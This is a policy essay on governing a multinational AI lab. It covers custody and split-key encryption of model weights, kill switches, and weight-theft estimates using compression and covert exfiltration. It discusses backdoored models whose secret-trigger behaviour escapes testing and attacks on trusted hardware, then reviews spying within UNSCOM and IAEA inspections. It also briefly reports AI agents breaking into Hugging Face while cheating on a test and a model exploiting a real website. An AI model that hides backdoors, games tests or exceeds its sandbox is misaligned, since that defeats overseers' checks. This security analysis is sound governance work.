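The F-35 suggests that governments will tolerate unequal access if they want the product badly enough. Twenty countries had signed up for the jet by March 2025, even though the United States refused to share its code. But the United States was paying about 86 percent of the development cost, and most buyers had no comparable alternative. The United States could expect similar deference in Forethought's AI project, where it would hold most of the votes. In the bridge-power lab, no member would have such an obvious claim to keep the weights from the others.

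Urenco's founders developed the technology jointly and supplied it as sealed black boxes only to plants outside the founding group. France comes closest to an exception, since Areva was an equal owner of ETC, but Areva joined more than 30 years after the original agreement and bought a design that already worked. The founders of an AI lab, by contrast, would be asked to pay for a model before it existed and then accept it sealed from whichever member had built it.

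A sealed model is also much harder to check than a sealed centrifuge. An operator can measure how much enriched uranium a plant produces and how pure it is. Centrifuges can be secretly sabotaged too, and the Stuxnet attack fed Iranian operators false readings while it damaged their machines, but the broken machines could be counted. A model with a hidden preference for one government could perform well on every routine task and give slanted advice only on a subject that mattered to that government.

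If the hidden behaviour appeared in one of every 10 million ordinary requests, a member that tried a million random requests would have about a 10 percent chance (1 − 0.9999999^1,000,000) of seeing it. The member would need about 30 million requests for a 95 percent chance, and would also have to recognise the bad answer. If the behaviour depended on a secret phrase, random testing would almost certainly miss it. Access to the weights would allow other kinds of test, but none could guarantee finding it.

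Sealed supply therefore suits a country that joins late, trusts the founders and mainly wants to use the model, but not founders who fear that one of them will tamper with it. Those founders would need to take part in training and have their own experts examine the model, even if the experts had to work at a guarded site and could not take a copy home. This would expose the weights and methods to more people, but a founder that could see neither would have to take the word of those who could, as foreign F-35 owners do when the US government tells them there is no kill switch.

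## Who holds the weights and the keys

Founders that refuse a sealed model from one member must agree where to keep the weights and who can unlock them. They could guard a single copy, give each member a copy, or encrypt the weights and divide the key among themselves. The choice determines which members could steal the model, seize it, block its use or destroy it.

### One copy, nine copies or a split key

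If the lab keeps a single copy of the weights, it has only one building to defend. But the state that hosts the building can send in its police, cut off the power or turn away foreign staff. A backup elsewhere would protect the members against losing the weights to fire or sabotage, though it would need a host state too.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) expects that states in a joint project may want their own copies of the weights. It suggests that a project with a secure enough system could send copies to licensed companies or public agencies in each country. No host could then cut off the others. But a thief could steal the weights from the least careful member, and every member could retrain its copy in private.

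The lab could hide a different label in each member's copy of the weights to trace a leak. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) embedded a label recording when and where a copy was made. Embedding it took a tenth of a second, and they could still read it after further training. They did not test whether a thief could deliberately remove it. The other members would also need the stolen weights to read the label, and a secret national programme would not publish them.

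Forethought prefers, "if technically feasible", to encrypt the weights and distribute parts to the nine founders, so that two-thirds of them must agree before anyone can decrypt the model.

Suppose a foreign intelligence service has an independent 10 percent chance of breaking into each of nine founders' secure sites. If every site holds a copy of the weights, the service has a 61 percent chance (1 − 0.9⁹) of stealing at least one, compared with 10 percent if only one site holds a copy. If the sites instead hold nine parts of a key and the service needs any six, its chance falls to about 0.006 percent. Splitting the key would help less in practice, because sites that run the same software have the same flaws. The 0.006 percent figure also applies only to a stored file, since a running model is easier to attack.

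| Arrangement | Who could steal the model | Who could seize it | Who could block its use | Who could destroy it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One secured copy | Anyone who breaches the site | The host state | The host state | The host state or a saboteur, unless there is a backup |
| A copy for each member | Anyone who breaches the weakest site | Every member already has it | Nobody, outside their own territory | Nobody acting alone |
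| Encrypted weights, key split six of nine | Anyone with six parts and the encrypted file, or with access to a running cluster | The host of a running cluster | Any four founders, or the host at its own site | Any four founders who delete their parts, once no readable copy is left |

### How Shamir's scheme divides a key

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a footnoted version of the plan, suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing, which relies on the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line.

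Three founders could split the secret number 42 so that any two of them can recover it. They choose a random slope, say 17, and draw the line y = 42 + 17x. Each founder receives the line's height at one point: 59 at x = 1, 76 at x = 2 and 93 at x = 3. If the first and third meet, they can see that the line rises 34 over two steps, or 17 per step, and subtract 17 from 59 to get 42. The first founder alone knows only that the line's height is 59 at x = 1, and a line through that point can have any height at x = 0. Real systems use remainders after division by a large prime number, so that a single share gives no hint of the secret.

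A higher threshold needs a more complicated curve. Three points determine a parabola, and six points determine a curve with five random coefficients:

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

Here s is the secret, and the nine founders receive f(1) to f(9). Any six together can work out s, while five learn nothing about it.

Splitting the key makes more sense than splitting the weights. A Shamir share is as large as the secret, so each founder would have to store a terabyte for its share of a one-terabyte model, whereas a share of a typical encryption key is 32 bytes. Every founder could also store the whole encrypted file, which is useless without the key.

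To decrypt the file under the basic scheme, six of the founders must combine their shares on one machine, whose operator could keep the assembled key and decrypt the file alone next time. Full threshold encryption avoids this by having each founder carry out part of the decryption without revealing their share, but the readable weights still end up on somebody's machine.

### What two-thirds of nine founders would mean

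Any six of the nine founders could decrypt the model together, even against the wishes of the other three. Any four could block decryption by refusing, since only five would remain. Raising the threshold to seven would let three founders block it, and lowering the threshold to five would require five to block it.

Of the 84 possible groups of six founders, 28 do not include the United States. Its allies could therefore unlock the weights over its objection, even though the treaty would let it veto their release, because decryption requires only enough shares of the key. The United States would probably insist on a second layer of encryption with its own key. That would let it block everyone else from decrypting the model, though it still could not decrypt the model alone.

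Existing alliances matter too. The Five Eyes countries together would be one share short of decrypting the model, and any one of the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea or Germany could supply it.

If four founders lost or deleted their shares, nobody could read the encrypted file again. A founder that left the project would keep its share. The others could re-encrypt the weights with a new key, but any six of the old shares would still open old copies of the file.

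### Seizing a cluster that is already running

Ordinary chips cannot calculate with encrypted weights. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* acknowledges that sensitive data "must exist unencrypted during computation", which makes the chips' computing cores attractive targets. A host state that took over a cluster while the model was running would not need anyone's key. Its soldiers could order staff to leave the machines on, and the host could use the model immediately and then try to copy the weights.

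Turning off the machines would clear the readable weights from their working memory, and the host would need six shares of the key to restart them. The other founders might therefore want the machines to shut down every day unless six founders renewed their permission. This would limit how long a host could use a seized cluster, though a day might be enough to copy the weights. It would also let four founders halt the lab by not renewing their permission.

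A split key protects a model least during training, because a large run can leave the weights readable on thousands of chips almost all the time for months. It works much better for backups, weights in transit and models not in use.

Two cryptographic methods could in principle prevent the host from seizing anything readable. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) explains that secure multi-party computation could split every parameter into shares that different parties would use to calculate an answer together. Homomorphic encryption lets a machine calculate with encrypted numbers, so only the keyholders can read the result. Both still require too much extra computing or communication to be practical for a frontier model.

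A cheaper option is to divide the model itself. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes having an internationally monitored data centre perform one small but crucial part of the calculation, such as a single layer of the model. That arrangement is meant for monitoring, but a joint lab could use it to deny any one host a complete model. A host with all the layers but one could probably retrain the missing layer for much less than the cost of the whole model. The founders would therefore have to divide the model more evenly, which would slow every answer as data passed between countries.

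### Kill switches

As a safeguard against an American takeover, Forethought would give the leaders of all the founding countries access to kill switches in the data centres. It does not specify whether one leader could use a switch without the others' consent.

If so, a single founder could halt the lab. If each of the nine founders had a 5 percent chance per year of doing so because of a mistake, a hacked system or a quarrel, the chance of at least one shutdown in a year would be 37 percent (1 − 0.95⁹). A founder could also threaten to stop the lab to get its way in a trade dispute.

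Requiring four founders to act together would reduce these risks, and four can already withhold the key. But four governments might not agree in time if soldiers were entering a data centre. One compromise would be to let any founder pause the machines for 48 hours once a year, but require four founders to extend the pause and six to erase the weights. Even if all nine used their pauses separately, the lab would lose only 18 days a year.

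The host also controls the building that contains the switch. If the switch needs a signal from abroad to stop the machines, the host can cut the cable before seizing the site. If the machines stop whenever the signal disappears, cutting the cable won't help the host, but an ordinary network failure could shut down the lab. Neither design can recall weights that the host has already copied elsewhere.

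Forethought concedes in a footnote that "Plausibly, the US wouldn't stand for this." It offers a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own, so no founder could halt everything. But if the founders divided the chips in proportion to their equity, the United States would own about 78 percent of them (52/67), and the other eight founders together could destroy only 22 percent. The surviving chips would probably still hold complete copies of the model. This would make an American takeover more expensive but would not prevent it.

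### How long it takes to steal a terabyte

Someone who cannot seize the machines has to copy the weights out of them, and an egress limit slows this down. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Moving it takes 2.2 hours at one gigabit per second and 93 days at one megabit per second. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* would build the limit into hardware, so that it held even if nobody noticed the attempted theft.

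One megabit per second can carry about 1.8 billion English words a day, or 5,000 words each for 360,000 people. That would be enough for a research lab and its member governments, but not for a worldwide service or one that generates video. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that text generally compresses better than weights do, so a lab could compress its answers and set a tighter limit. It also proposes that the most capable models answer only short questions from a weaker model, which would write the full reply.

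Thieves can also compress the weights and later repair the resulting damage with further training. Brown and colleagues reduced a model with 1.5 billion parameters to a sixteenth of its original size, or a little over one bit per parameter. After retraining, it scored 54.9 percent on a standard knowledge test, compared with 56.5 percent originally. At one bit per parameter, the 93-day theft would take about 12 days.

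Compression worked much less well on a larger model, with 7 billion parameters. When the team compressed it to about 1.5 bits per parameter, its score fell from 70.5 to 48.5 percent, though they retrained it far less. Measurements of a 70-billion-parameter model suggest that bigger models may be easier to compress, but the team did not test how well that model worked afterwards. If a thief could compress a frontier model to a hundredth of its size at two bytes per parameter, stealing it would take less than two days. A lab should therefore base its limit on the smallest copy a thief could use, not the size of its own file.

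A shorter theft is also harder to catch. If the lab has a 1 percent chance of detecting it each day, a 93-day theft escapes notice 39 percent of the time and a 12-day theft 89 percent of the time.

A thief can steal the weights slowly by hiding pieces of them in the model's ordinary answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model stolen over months or years may be worthless by the time the theft is complete. A member state with a weak national programme might still want the model.

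Rinberg and colleagues also propose a way to slow such thefts. A separate, trusted machine repeats the model's calculations with the same random seed and checks whether the model would have chosen those words. In their tests on a model with 30 billion parameters, a thief could use less than 0.5 percent of the outgoing data to hide anything. They estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

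These calculations assume that the weights leave over a network, but a terabyte also fits on a pocket-sized drive. Searches at the door would therefore matter as much as the limit on the network connection, and guards from several member states would have to search people together.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* also requires some use of portable drives. It keeps the weights in "weight enclaves", isolated groups of machines that each occupy a single facility. It prohibits direct network connections between enclaves in different facilities, so large transfers between them must travel on encrypted drives. The standard says that training one model across several sites "may prove infeasible" under this rule, but suggests that some kinds of training might be able to exchange updates by drive once a day. Forethought's founders might therefore have to choose one host for the largest training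 runs or accept weaker security.

### Protected chips and two attacks from 2025

A trusted execution environment is meant to let a member run the model in its own building without being able to read the weights. As *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains, the hardware encrypts the machine's memory with keys that the operator's software never receives. It also detects tampering and produces a signed report on the software it has loaded, a process called attestation. The model's owner can check this report before sending the decryption key. Founders holding shares of a key could use the same check to release the weights only to a machine running a program they had approved.

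These products are already on sale. NVIDIA claims that a model's owner "retains exclusive control" of weights running on a customer's premises. Pattern Labs and Anthropic have published design principles for using such hardware to protect the model and its users' data, and a member state would want both protected.

In 2025 researchers disclosed two attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that extract secrets from protected machines with a device placed between a server and its memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that both exploit the way current processors encrypt memory, and that a full fix requires hardware changes. An attacker needs physical access, so machines in a well-guarded data centre are safer. That helps a cloud company's customers, but in a joint lab the host state could order the guards to let its engineers in.

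Some attacks do not require access to the building. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted a root secret from one generation of AMD server processors. NVIDIA's protection depends partly on such processors and, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), inherits their assumptions about what an attacker can do. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* says that commercial makers exclude physical attacks from the threats their products are meant to stop. It calls for AI chips that protect themselves without relying on the main processor, and warns that such features take years to develop.

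### Sealed modules and purpose-built sites

A tamper-resistant weight module would be a sealed unit designed to keep the weights inside and erase them, or the keys to them, if someone tried to open it. It would address the host-state problem more directly than current chips do, but one for frontier models still has to be designed and built. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank areas of AI security by importance. Trusted execution environments and similar protections came fourth, and the module came eighth.

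The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* describes a site whose main network has no connection to the outside world. Weight enclaves within that network run only code that the lab has tested and signed. Researchers may experiment elsewhere on the network but may not write and run code interactively in an enclave. For operations on the weights that need two people, the standard suggests dividing the necessary secret between them. This is the same principle as splitting a key among states, and a multinational lab could require the two people to come from different countries.

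Links between sites on the wider network must pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. A joint lab could buy them from companies in two member states that distrust each other. The standard is still a first draft, and the task force behind it aims to make this level of security achievable by 2028 or 2029. Official guidance is also at an early stage. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, was only an initial public draft in July.

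RAND's design for secure inference data centres, published in August 2026, would divide their systems into strictly separated parts. Data diodes, which let information flow in only one direction, would connect some of the parts. Engineers would use mathematical proofs to check that the most critical components behave as intended. RAND argues that proven technology is enough to build the centres today, but it recommends that interested organisations begin detailed design and prototyping, so the centres are still at the planning stage.

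The design would suit members that only want to use a finished model. RAND recommends the centres for national security and emergency response, where users may tolerate fixed software and limited connections. But the design is intended to stop foreign intelligence services, which do not control the local police. A host state that has the machines and plenty of time is harder to stop, so the other founders would need their own guards and engineers at the site.

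### Who would trust the chip maker

Attestation relies on a signed report, and the signature is only as reliable as the secrets behind it, which the manufacturer controls. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American companies. If an American agency obtained the right secrets, it could make an unprotected computer look like a protected one, and the other founders might then send the weights to that computer. Britain or Australia might accept this risk, as they did with the F-35's software, but China, if it joined, would be very unlikely to.

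Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider how rival states could trust the same security hardware. Experts from several countries could review an existing design, but its makers may have rushed it to market and planned for weaker attackers. A subtle backdoor would also be hard to find afterwards. If the countries developed a new design together, each country's engineers would have to justify every choice to the others, but this would take longer.

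If states could not cooperate even on that, two blocs could each make a security chip to the same specification. Everything would pass through both chips, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Neither bloc would need to trust the other's chip, but both would still have to trust the casing around the pair. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one bloc's casing inside the other's.

The factory would need inspectors too. Aarne and Petrie calculate that testing one finished device in every thousand would give a 63 percent chance of catching a batch that contained 1,000 altered devices. They note that stealing a model may require only one altered device, which the same test would have a 0.1 percent chance of finding. Assigning devices to buyers at random would help, because the saboteur could not be sure that the altered one would reach the lab.

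No such jointly trusted chip is on the market, so a lab founded soon would have to rely on American ones. The United States would also host half of Forethought's data centres, so it would be the founder best able to defeat both the locks on the building and the protections in the chips. A split key would restrain the smaller founders and outside thieves much more than the United States, which it was mainly meant to restrain. The other founders could continue without the United States if they kept the encrypted file and enough computing capacity on their own territory, six of the eight agreed, and the United States did not hold a compulsory key.

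## How intelligence services used UNSCOM and the IAEA

If one founder of a multinational AI lab hosts a data centre, the others will want to inspect it. Inspectors inevitably see more than their task requires, and the governments that send them may want that extra information. The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), which searched Iraq for banned weapons from 1991 to 1998, shows how this can happen. Iran has accused the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, of similar spying, and the IAEA has accused Iran of collecting the agency's secrets.

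### What UNSCOM borrowed from governments

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA handled the nuclear part and UNSCOM the rest. UNSCOM relied mainly on staff lent and paid by national governments, according to a plan for its successor published by the United Nations (2000). Governments also donated much of its equipment. Blix (2000) adds in *The Role of International Monitoring, Inspection and Verification* that only a limited number of states contributed, so people stopped seeing UNSCOM as representing the UN as a whole.

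UNSCOM got aerial photographs from a U-2 spy plane on loan from the CIA, as Frontline's *Spying on Saddam* (1999) recounts. It also needed people who could interpret them. Scott Ritter, a former US Marine intelligence officer who joined UNSCOM in 1991, said such people worked for intelligence services and the UN had none of its own. He was dissatisfied with the CIA's analysis, and in 1995 UNSCOM's chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekeus, let him start taking U-2 film to Israel with American permission. The Israelis could say who worked in a building or what had been delivered there, and in return they saw American imagery.

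David Kay, who led early inspections in Iraq, called cooperation with intelligence services "a bargain with the devil". He thought the services would eventually use their access for their own missions, often for legitimate reasons.

### Listening for hidden weapons

UNSCOM's inspectors often arrived at a suspected site to find it empty. In August 1995 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected and revealed how much Iraq was still hiding. UNSCOM responded with an operation called Shake the Tree. Inspectors arrived unannounced at a sensitive site while the U-2 flew overhead to spot vehicles leaving. Other equipment recorded Iraqi guards radioing colleagues to warn them and tell them what to move.

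A January 1999 *Washington Post* article, reproduced in Klevnas's *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*, describes the listening operation. Ritter asked Israel for commercial radio scanners, and Ekeus approved the first missions in 1996. Inspectors carried the scanners into Iraq, and the recordings went by hand to Britain, Israel and the United States for decoding. UNSCOM therefore depended on those governments to learn what its inspectors had recorded. According to Gellman (1999), Ekeus complained to the head of the CIA in September 1996 that UNSCOM had carried out three such missions and been "denied access to the data".

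The units that hid Iraq's weapons also guarded Saddam, and used the same encrypted frequencies for both jobs. Anyone who understood how they hid the weapons would also learn about Saddam's protection, and that information was valuable to a government that wanted to overthrow him. Ekeus said he had told members of the Security Council about this overlap in early 1997.

In March 1998 the United States took over the listening operation and replaced the portable scanners with automatic receivers. These sent Iraqi communications to the National Security Agency (NSA), the American eavesdropping service. Washington let only two people at UNSCOM see the results: Richard Butler, Ekeus's Australian successor, and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer. Washington said it gave them everything relevant to banned weapons and kept the rest. UNSCOM could not confirm this, although the Americans once let some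 of its officials inspect raw material at the NSA after they became suspicious. American officials said the change protected inspectors from being caught with scanners. Ritter said Washington had pushed Britain and Israel out to gain control of the intelligence.

The US government confirmed the main facts of this operation in January 1999. It had denied using intelligence collected in connection with UNSCOM for its own purposes. Officials now described that intelligence as a by-product of the weapons search, according to *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999). Butler still insisted that UNSCOM had never spied for anybody or facilitated spying.

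### Antennas in the camera relays

American intelligence apparently hid a second operation from UNSCOM's chairmen. The evidence comes from an article by Gellman (1999), which cites classified documents and unnamed American officials. UNSCOM had cameras at more than 300 Iraqi sites, and inspectors originally had to drive out to collect the tapes. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad through a chain of radio relays. The American technicians who built and maintained the relays were intelligence operatives, and they had hidden antennas in the relays to pick up the Iraqi army's microwave links, whose narrow beams are difficult to intercept from aircraft or satellites.

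The intercepted messages mostly concerned ordinary troops rather than banned weapons. One American official said the United States wanted its own access so that it would not depend on a multinational body that might stop operating. Officials also thought the spying was unlikely to be discovered.

UNSCOM's technical staff did detect unexplained bursts of radio signals whenever a U-2 passed overhead. An Iranian agent in Baghdad also noticed encrypted transmissions and told Tehran that the Americans might be eavesdropping from the UN's Baghdad headquarters. British intelligence intercepted the message and asked the NSA about it in May 1997, but got no explanation. Britain was the United States' closest intelligence ally, so even the Five Eyes members of Forethought's proposed AI project could not count on one another to disclose such an operation.

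The US government would neither confirm nor deny that it had hidden the antennas. Its spokesmen declined to repeat their earlier categorical denial that it had placed covert agents on UNSCOM's teams. A White House spokesman quoted in CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* said everything the United States did was meant to help UNSCOM find hidden weapons. Ekeus at first thought the story "can't be true", because Iraqi counterintelligence kept taking the relay stations apart and should have found the antennas. The next month he told Frontline the operation showed "a fatal lack of judgment". Gellman's account is probably right, but without an official admission it is less certain than the story of the scanners.

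### Ritter's suspicions

In a separate Frontline interview, *What UNSCOM Achieved*, Ritter said he had once found activity in Iraq that looked like unauthorised American intelligence work. He took his concerns to Duelfer, who he said advised him to stop looking into it or face trouble with the FBI. According to Gellman's sources, the CIA had already told Duelfer about the hidden antennas so that UNSCOM's staff would not interfere. Duelfer did not return Gellman's calls. Ritter gave Duelfer a written memorandum but never went to Ekeus. "I'm American, above all else," he explained. He conceded that he might have been wrong about what he saw.

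Some of Ritter's other claims are weaker. In June 1996, nine covert CIA operatives were on an UNSCOM team that inspected Special Republican Guard sites, while the United States was backing a coup that relied on units of the same force. Ritter says the nine were doing UNSCOM's work, and acknowledges having "no direct evidence" that they also helped the plotters. He also believes American planners used his team's discoveries to choose bombing targets in December 1998. Butler doubted this, because the United States had many other sources. An article in FAS (1999) identifies the Special Collection Service, a joint CIA and NSA unit, as the most likely organiser of the eavesdropping and suggests that Australians may have helped.

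### How UNSCOM lost access to Iraq

For years, Iraq had accused UNSCOM of spying. In late 1997 it expelled the American inspectors and threatened to shoot down the U-2. It let the inspectors return after Russia intervened. UNSCOM withdrew all its staff in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq then refused to readmit them.

The most damaging press reports appeared between January and March 1999, so they cannot have caused the withdrawal, but they made a return much harder. The Arms Control Association wrote that they might have "fatally undermined" UNSCOM's credibility. They also gave Russia, China and France, which already wanted a softer approach to Iraq, a strong argument for replacing UNSCOM. Confidants of UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan told Gellman that Annan had convincing evidence of improper American eavesdropping, but his spokesman said the next day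 that he had no evidence that UNSCOM had assisted US intelligence.

Kay argued that Iraq itself had undermined UNSCOM. He was largely right, since Iraq hid its weapons from the start and obstructed inspectors years before the eavesdropping began. It would probably have resisted even an inspection body that no intelligence service had infiltrated. But proof that some of its accusations were true gave it strong propaganda. UN inspectors did not return until November 2002.

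### UNMOVIC's new rules

In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, would lead. A UN panel had recommended that inspectors be UN employees wherever possible, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. Under UNMOVIC's plan, the UN would pay the commission's staff, and Article 100 of the UN Charter would forbid them to take instructions from governments. UNMOVIC could use a government-paid expert only in special circumstances and with Blix's express approval. It received 0.8 percent of Iraq's oil revenue, so it could buy its own equipment.

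Governments could still supply intelligence, but only through Blix or a single office, whose head would share sensitive material only with Blix and people he named. Intelligence was supposed to flow only from governments to the inspectors, but staff could ask a government for clarification or tell it what interested them, which might reveal where they planned to look next. Blix also renounced electronic eavesdropping, even if the Security Council's resolutions would have allowed it. An inspector who happened to learn about Iraq's conventional forces had to keep the information confidential.

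The change left UNMOVIC without some experienced people. By April 2000 about two-thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left, though many might have gone anyway because inspections had stopped. The others had to compete with outsiders for the new jobs. Blix expected to hire some of them to preserve UNSCOM's institutional memory, according to the Arms Control Association's *Blix Assumes Charge of UNMOVIC*. United Nations records show that by late 2000 UNMOVIC had 43 core staff from 20 countries and another 23 trained inspectors available when needed.

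### How the IAEA chooses inspectors and handles secrets

The IAEA employs its own inspectors, and its statute forbids them to take instructions from governments. Under its standard safeguards agreement, which dates from the early 1970s, the agency proposes each inspector to the country concerned, giving their qualifications and nationality. The country has 30 days to reply. It can object then or later, and if it does, the agency must propose someone else. If repeated refusals hinder inspections, the board of governors can take up the matter. A protocol adopted in 1997 makes appointments easier in countries that accept it, because an inspector is approved unless the country objects within three months.

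A country can use this veto to exclude suspected spies, but also very effective inspectors. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its approval of several inspectors. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said Iran had removed about a third of the core group of most experienced inspectors assigned to the country.

The standard agreement also requires the IAEA to protect industrial secrets and other confidential information. Only staff who need the information for their work may see it, though the agency can give its board details that bear on a country's compliance. A country may ask inspectors to study especially sensitive designs on its own premises.

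Until 1991 the IAEA mainly checked the sites and materials that countries declared. It missed Iraq's secret uranium enrichment programme, and afterwards began to use satellite images and intelligence from governments. It has to test that intelligence, because a government may be mistaken or trying to mislead. In 2003, for example, it found that documents about a supposed Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were forged.

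### Iran's accusations and the agency's missing secrets

Iran has long accused the IAEA of letting its enemies see inspection data. In June 2025, when Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites and killed several nuclear scientists, Iranian officials alleged that the agency had given Israel information about their programme and the people working on it. The agency rejected the accusation. Israel had good sources of its own and had stolen a large archive of Iranian nuclear documents in 2018, so the attacks do not show that an inspector leaked anything.

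An attacker might not need a leak. The IAEA reports its findings on Iran to member governments, including the United States, which joined the bombing. These reports also reach journalists. JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed* says the Associated Press obtained the confidential report of 13 November 2026, and Report's *Iran expects no change in cooperation with IAEA* (2026) credits Reuters with disclosing its contents the same day. The agency can discipline its own employees but has little power over the governments that receive its reports.

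Secrets have also leaked to Iran. In 2022 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Iranian officials had obtained confidential IAEA documents in the 2000s and used them to prepare answers to the agency's questions. The newspaper's evidence came from the archive Israel had stolen. In May 2025 the IAEA told its board that it had conclusive evidence that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents. Iran denied this. Someone who knows an inspector's questions in advance can prepare a consistent false story, or move equipment before anyone asks to see it.

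Iran's parliament voted to suspend cooperation with the IAEA after the June 2025 strikes, and an agreement that September to resume inspections soon collapsed. American and Israeli strikes began a second war on 28 February 2026. By mid-November inspectors had still not seen the bombed sites, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026), although they had visited the Bushehr power plant in September. The IAEA does not know what has happened to 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which could be enough for ten weapons if enriched further. Its board referred Iran to the Security Council in September, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

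Iran says it will not admit inspectors to the damaged sites until the war has definitively ended. Its deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, also suggested that the agency probably wanted access to assess how well American weapons had worked. He offered no evidence for this, but inspectors looking for the uranium would have to record which tunnels and halls had survived, and a military planner would want the same information to assess the strikes.

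### Leaks in both directions

A country under inspection fears that other governments will use the inspectors to spy on it, and the inspecting body fears that the country will learn its plans and evidence. The table lists the main rules against each kind of leak and their drawbacks.

| Who is spying | Rule | Cost in expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Members on the inspected country | UNMOVIC paid its own staff and restricted the use of experts on loan | It was harder to employ specialists who worked only for governments |
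| Members on the inspected country | UNMOVIC did not eavesdrop and gave no intelligence in return | It lost a way to study concealment, and governments had less reason to help |
| Members on the inspected country | The IAEA lets a country reject individual inspectors | The country can remove the inspectors who know it best |
| The inspected country on the inspectors | UNMOVIC limited knowledge of inspection sites and dates to those who needed it | Colleagues could not correct plans they had not seen |
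| The inspected country on the inspectors | The IAEA restricts confidential data to staff who need them | Fewer experts can compare evidence from different places |

The rules can also work against each other. A broadly recruited staff is less likely to serve one powerful government, but it may include more people whom the inspected country can recruit or threaten. Keeping inspection plans secret protects them from that country but also helps an inspector's home government hide an operation from the rest of the team. The engineer who designed UNSCOM's relays told its managers so little about his work that he repeatedly clashed with its director of operations, an American colonel whom Washington eventually recalled.

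In a multinational AI lab, each host state would be both a member and a country under inspection. It might have good reason to fear that a foreign team sent to check its data centre would map the network to prepare for a later theft. The lab could buy monitoring equipment itself and have technicians from at least two countries, including the host state, open and test it. Such a test might have exposed the antennas hidden in UNSCOM's equipment, but the lab's technicians would need to understand the equipment they tested as well as its designer did.

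A host could also be allowed to reject a few inspectors without giving a reason, perhaps two a year, and need an independent panel's agreement to reject more. Iran could not have removed so many experienced inspectors at once under such a rule. Ritter took his suspicions to a fellow American who, if Gellman's sources are right, already knew about a secret American operation. In a lab, the multinational office that takes reports of recruitment approaches could also take reports of such suspicions, and staff should be able to choose an investigator who isn't from the country they suspect. Even then, someone like Ritter might put loyalty to his own country first.

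## What members may inspect without receiving a copy

A member that cannot examine the joint lab's model has to trust the members that can. But each inspector the lab admits is another person an intelligence service could recruit to reach the weights and methods. The lab can still allow some inspection without handing out copies, because some kinds of inspection reveal much less than others.

### Why members would want to look, and why the lab might refuse

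Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, argues for deep access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argues that outsiders who test only the finished model start too late. For example, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, the problem had arisen much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on how a developer monitors its models, which nobody can learn by questioning a model. Members of a joint lab would have another reason to want this access, since one of them might have altered the model during training.

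Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) warn in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that inspectors who enter a data centre to check its computing capacity may also learn about weaknesses in its hardware and security systems. A rival that helps design an inspection tool could hide a flaw in it and later use it to fake compliance. A government that tests whether a model can help build a nuclear weapon may also reveal some of its own secrets through its questions.

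Inspection and security conflict most during training. To catch a member altering the model, inspectors would need to see the data, code and intermediate versions, which are also what a thief would most want.

### Five levels of access

| Access | What a member can verify | What it could learn or steal | What limits the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reports | Whether the lab's account is consistent | Whatever the lab writes down | Redactions |
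| Questions put to the model | How the model answers them | Some of its abilities, through distillation | Caps on questions; answers that stay on site |
| Tests with safeguards removed | What the model can do when it doesn't refuse | Dangerous instructions and richer material for distillation | Isolated machines and supervised sessions |
| Study of the internals in a guarded facility | Whether the code, training records and weights support the lab's claims | Methods that inspectors remember, and possibly the weights | Searches, logs and restricted contact with home |
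| A full copy | Anything it has the skill and hardware to test | The whole model | Only a promise not to misuse it |

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, relied mainly on written material when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists the non-public evidence, which included five passages missing from the published report, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. A reviewer with this material can find gaps in an argument, but a lab that wanted to hide tampering could write a consistent false account.

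According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access in early 2026 to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write before answering. This reasoning can reveal a plan to deceive that the final answer conceals. It could also help a competitor copy the model's abilities.

Tests with safeguards removed can go wrong even if every inspector is honest. OpenAI has described how an outside tester's misconfigured environment let a model reach the internet and exploit a real website.

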